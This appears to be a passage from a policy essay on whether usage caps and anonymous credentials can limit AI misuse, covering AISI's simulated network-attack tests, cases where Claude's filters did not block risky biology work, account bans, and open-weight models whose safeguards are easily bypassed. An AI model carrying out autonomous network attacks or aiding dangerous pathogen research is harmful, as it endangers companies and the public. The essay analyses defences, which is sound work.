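Some of the most serious misuse needs only a few credentials. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks without human help. A full attack on one of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete every step, in three of its ten attempts. According to AISI, its test networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts. An attack on a well-defended company would probably be harder.

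A cap on text tokens might slow such an attack a little. With a cap of 5 million a day, an attempt that used all 100 million would take 20 days with one credential, or one day with 20. Twenty phone verifications would cost $5.20.

Dangerous biology work can require even less use. Anthropic found that one customer of a reseller had used Claude to draft a complete grant application for research on live poxviruses in about an hour. The work could serve medicine as well as weapons, and Claude's safety filters did not block it. In another case, a bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. For example, 3,000 messages over 30 days would average 100 a day.

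A cap low enough to stop these users would also stop the hospital pharmacist, so the provider has to rely on the model's refusals, filters that read each request, and restricting the most dangerous capabilities to people it has vetted. Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot separate good from bad intent in advanced biology, and that safe access will also require information about accounts and institutions. Anonymous credentials with a cap do not provide that information.

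### The same cap on named accounts

If the same attester makes the same checks, N anonymous credentials cost an attacker as much as N named accounts. With a cap of K requests each, both give the attacker N × K requests. Anonymous credentials and named accounts differ only after enrolment.

A named account used for abuse usually does not last as long as an anonymous credential. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to another group, but the ban forced it to use up more accounts. If a provider takes five days on average to ban an abusive account, while an anonymous credential lasts 30 days, the anonymous attacker pays one sixth as much per request for enrolment. The provider could make credentials expire after five days and require a new check each time, but honest users would have to repeat the check too.

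Accounts also make it easier to find the other members of a group. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts partly because they shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. With unlinkable credentials, the provider loses most of the evidence it would get from usage patterns. The attester still sees how people enrol, so it could notice thousands of applications from a few hundred internet addresses.

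A provider with accounts can also save its strictest checks for suspicious customers. Anthropic may require an identity document when it sees signs that somebody is reselling access, and it bans accounts that do not comply. If users are anonymous, the provider cannot tell the attester whom to check again, so it may have to demand documents from everyone at enrolment.

Anonymity could make that demand easier to accept. The pharmacist might refuse to give a passport to a company that stores questions about patients and managers, but might agree to show it to a separate body that never sees a prompt. The AI company would then have no passport images to lose in a breach. Stolen logins would also reveal less. In the data Kirk examined, nearly 18% of one common type of login token contained readable personal details such as names, phone numbers or email addresses.

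If this made it practical to replace a phone check with a limit of one credential per person, the anonymous cap could be stricter than today's caps on named accounts. An attacker who now needs thousands of text messages would instead need thousands of people willing to lend their credentials. This is only a possibility, because no frontier lab has tried it with its general API.

### Models without a provider

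An API cap has no effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI estimate that these models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. Users can easily get around the models' safeguards because nobody controls access.

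AISI warns that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the more recent advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models already have an ability, a cap on a closed model mostly affects the convenience and cost of misusing it. A cap can slow misuse of newer abilities only until an open model catches up, and distillation may shorten that time if the company that copies a model then publishes the copy.

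Open models also offer privacy without any credential. If the pharmacist has a powerful enough computer, they can run an open model on it and ask all three questions there, and no provider will receive the text, the time or the internet address. The answers may be worse than those of the best closed models, and the only limit on use is the speed of the machine.
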